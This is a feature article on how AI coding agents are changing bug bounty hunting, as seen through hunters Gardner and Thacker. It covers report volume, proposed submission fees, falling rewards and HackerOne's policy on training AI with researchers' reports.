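In spring 2025, Gardner named three uses for AI to Bugcrowd: writing code and scripts, making tools less awkward to use, and analysing source code. He told the trade magazine Intelligent CISO the same year that many hackers feared for their jobs, but that "true hackers" knew AI was "just another tool in their toolkit". He said they would have to work it into their methods because they couldn't ignore it. He had listed Claude Code for Bugcrowd as a tool for analysing source code, and a year later he was using it to attack live targets while he did something else.

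He and Thacker were publicly discussing hackbots by July 2025, in Critical Thinking's *Is this how Bug Bounty Ends?* (2025). In Episode 174, in May 2026, Gardner called the state of the field "concerning" and said it was moving faster than he had anticipated. He still expected plenty of work for hunters for at least five years, because people who aren't software engineers can now put code into production. He had just made an app himself by talking to Claude, but had never looked at the code and had no idea what functions it exposed.

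Thacker was more pessimistic. He expected AI to write safer code, and expected AI code review and companies' own hackbots to remove many of the remaining flaws before outsiders found them. The two mainly disagree about whether careless new code will arrive faster than these checks improve. Gardner's argument is a reason to expect work to continue, but not for five years specifically.

### A flaw behind a binary format

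Gardner's favourite find with Claude Code was a cross-site scripting flaw on what he called one of the best-known domains on the web. He described the flaw as one of the "crowning jewels" of his career. He didn't name the domain, so outsiders can't check the claim.

To exploit the flaw, he had to work with protobuf, a Google format that packs data into bytes without field names. Each field begins with a code for its number and type, which in a text field is followed by the text's length. For example, a message whose first field is the text "hi" is four bytes, written 0A 02 68 69. The 0A means field 1, of a type that has a length, 02 is the length, and the last two bytes are the letters. A tester who replaces "hi" with a script also has to correct the length, and the outer length too if the message sits inside a larger one. The tester may also have to work out what each field does, because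 the names are in separate definition files.

This work is slow by hand, but a coding agent can quickly write an encoder and try many variations. Gardner credited Claude with help on "the nuts and bolts". He also argued that a strong conceptual grasp of bug bounties matters more now, because AI makes an attack easy to carry out once a hunter has thought of it. This bug fits his argument, though he didn't say who or what first spotted the flaw.

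He had probably discussed the same bug on the podcast. Critical Thinking released *Protobuf Hacking, AI-Powered Bug Hunting, and Self-Improving Claude Workflows* in March 2026, and in April he spent about six minutes on a protobuf XSS in an episode of tips from his own hacking, according to the podcast's notes.

### More reports, but are they as good?

Gardner said in June that AI had made him faster and that he was filing more reports, without much effect on their quality or on duplicates. He gave no counts, so this is an expert's impression of his own work. His claim about quality is plausible because he knows what a valid report needs and has a validator to remove some of the bad ones.

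The effect of AI tools on duplicate reports is harder to judge. Gardner said in May that every show-and-tell presenter at his last live event had credited Claude Code, so it no longer sets him apart from his strongest competitors. In the same conversation, Thacker said he had found three flaws of the highest severity within half an hour on a new Bugcrowd programme. Gardner had also just tried a new programme there, and Claude had found a way to forge login tokens in less than 15 minutes while he sat with friends. He wondered whether he and Thacker had reported the same flaw, but they compared targets and found that they hadn't. Even so, if one agent can find a flaw in 15 minutes, another can probably find it easily too. Programmes have also fallen behind on assessing reports, so some duplicates may not have been identified yet.

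HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) dates the surge to February, when new models and tools came out and report volume across the industry began rising to more than double its earlier level. Elsewhere, HackerOne says that submissions rose 76%, presumably over a different period, and that unresolved critical flaws have grown 25-fold. The growth in unresolved flaws suggests that many of the new reports are real and that companies can't fix the flaws fast enough.

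Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) found that the share of reports in which hunters said they had some AI assistance rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in spring 2026. This figure doesn't measure quality, and it would include careful work like Gardner's. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes both a flood of low-value "slop" and a rising number of reproducible flaws that models find at machine speed.

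The strongest complaints have come from small teams. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project cURL, wrote in May 2025 that AI slop was "effectively" a denial-of-service attack on the project, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison republished. Stenberg had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help. According to Sophos, cURL stopped paying rewards in January 2026.

Gardner's impression and these complaints can both be right. In Episode 174, he pointed to figures from the platform Intigriti, where submissions grew by 328% between 2022 and 2025 while the valid share stayed constant. Suppose a programme used to get 100 reports, of which 30 were valid. After the same growth it would get 428, of which 128 would be valid. Average quality would be unchanged, but staff would have to reject 300 reports instead of 70. Intigriti's figures stop before the surge of 2026, so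 the valid share may have fallen since, and a bounty platform has an interest in playing down slop.

Programmes are responding with their own agents. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu argues that a general model can summarise a report but can't reliably assess it without information about the product's architecture, its known false positives and its rules on duplicates. Nitu leaves the final verdict to people. This is much like Gardner's setup, in which a machine discards the obvious failures and a person decides about the rest.

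### Charging hunters to submit

Thacker sits on hacker advisory boards at HackerOne and Bugcrowd. In Episode 174, he suggested that struggling programmes could go private, ask for video proof, admit only trusted hunters, raise the minimum "signal" (HackerOne's score for the quality of a hunter's past reports), or pay less for minor flaws.

Gardner preferred video proof and a small fee for each report. The platform HackenProof had tried fees, and Thacker recalled that $2 made no difference, $5 stopped about 80% of the slop, and $8 to $10 stopped nearly all of it. HackenProof refunds the fee if the flaw is valid, and Gardner thought nobody with a bug worth thousands of dollars would mind paying. But Thacker's figures cover only the slop, and a fee could also put off some people with real bugs. Gardner accepted that the fee would affect newcomers and not established hunters, and wished the newcomers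 luck. This is an odd position for a mentor who tells beginners to expect hundreds of hours of failure, because the fee would make them pay for some of it. The conversation included a remedy, in which an established hunter would vouch for a beginner, who would then get perhaps $50 of free submissions.

Gardner was less keen on the other ideas. He checked HackerOne's leaderboard and saw that a minimum signal of five would exclude many of the top 100. Thacker also suggested cutting the bounties of hunters who file bad reports, so that anyone who found a real flaw could still report it. Gardner objected that programmes needed immediate relief from the backlog, which this would do little to provide.

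Gardner said he would understand if programmes paid less for low- and medium-severity flaws, but he didn't want them to. He had praised those flaws as worth hunting, but hackbots were now very good at finding them, and he was worried about the whole ecosystem.

His co-hosts had released their most pessimistic episode, "Bug Bounty is Dead and AI Killed it", without him a week earlier. Positive Technologies' *Bug bounty programs under AI pressure* (2026) summarises the episode's argument, which was that Google had cut rewards for lesser flaws in Android and Chrome and that automated penetration tests now cost as little as $100 to $500. Gardner teased Thacker about making a "Doomer episode" but agreed there was cause for concern.

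Some bounties have fallen. Lyons (2026) reported in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, had cut its rewards for critical flaws by more than 75%. In tl;dr sec, the hacker Luke Stephens attributes the fall to supply rising while demand hasn't, because anyone with a subscription to a leading model can now find bugs that used to take years of experience. Demand has grown in at least one area, though. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* for 2025/2026 states that the inclusion of AI in programmes' scope rose 270% in a year.

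The best hunters may be doing better than ever. In June 2026 the podcast interviewed BruteCat, who hacks Google with AI, in an episode titled "600k in ~3 months". Thacker said in May that Gardner was also having an incredible year, so Gardner's worry about the ecosystem doesn't seem to come from a drop in his own income.

### Who may learn from a hacker's report?

Hunters also worry that platforms will use their reports to build automated competitors. A good report explains how to find and exploit a flaw, so it would be useful training material. The argument intensified in early 2026 after HackerOne launched a penetration testing service that combines AI agents with human experts. In SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, denies that the company trains generative models on researchers' submissions.

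Gardner discussed the dispute in a solo episode on 12 February, covering a clause in HackerOne's terms and the complaints about falling bounties. A week later he and Thacker interviewed Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and chief technology officer. Critical Thinking's published notes list about 35 minutes on the company's AI terms, the new service and the sale of data, followed by a segment on bounties. The notes don't include Rice's answers or whether Gardner accepted them. Gardner's co-hosts debated training data in May without him, so that debate isn't evidence of his views.

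*Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026) states that HackerOne doesn't train, fine-tune or otherwise improve models on confidential data from customers or researchers. The company holds its AI suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, to the same rule, and they keep no data once a task is finished. Stephens isn't worried about platforms training on reports.

But HackerOne's agents do read reports. Singh and Prins list researchers' submissions among the material that agents use as context, and one kind of agent tries to build a working exploit from a report. An agent can therefore draw on a hunter's work without any change to the underlying model. HackerOne limits each agent to the programmes and findings it has permission to see, which should stop one customer's reports from helping to test another's systems. The policy doesn't appear to rule out using a hunter's old report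 to test the same customer's systems again, and it doesn't provide for paying the hunter if that happens.
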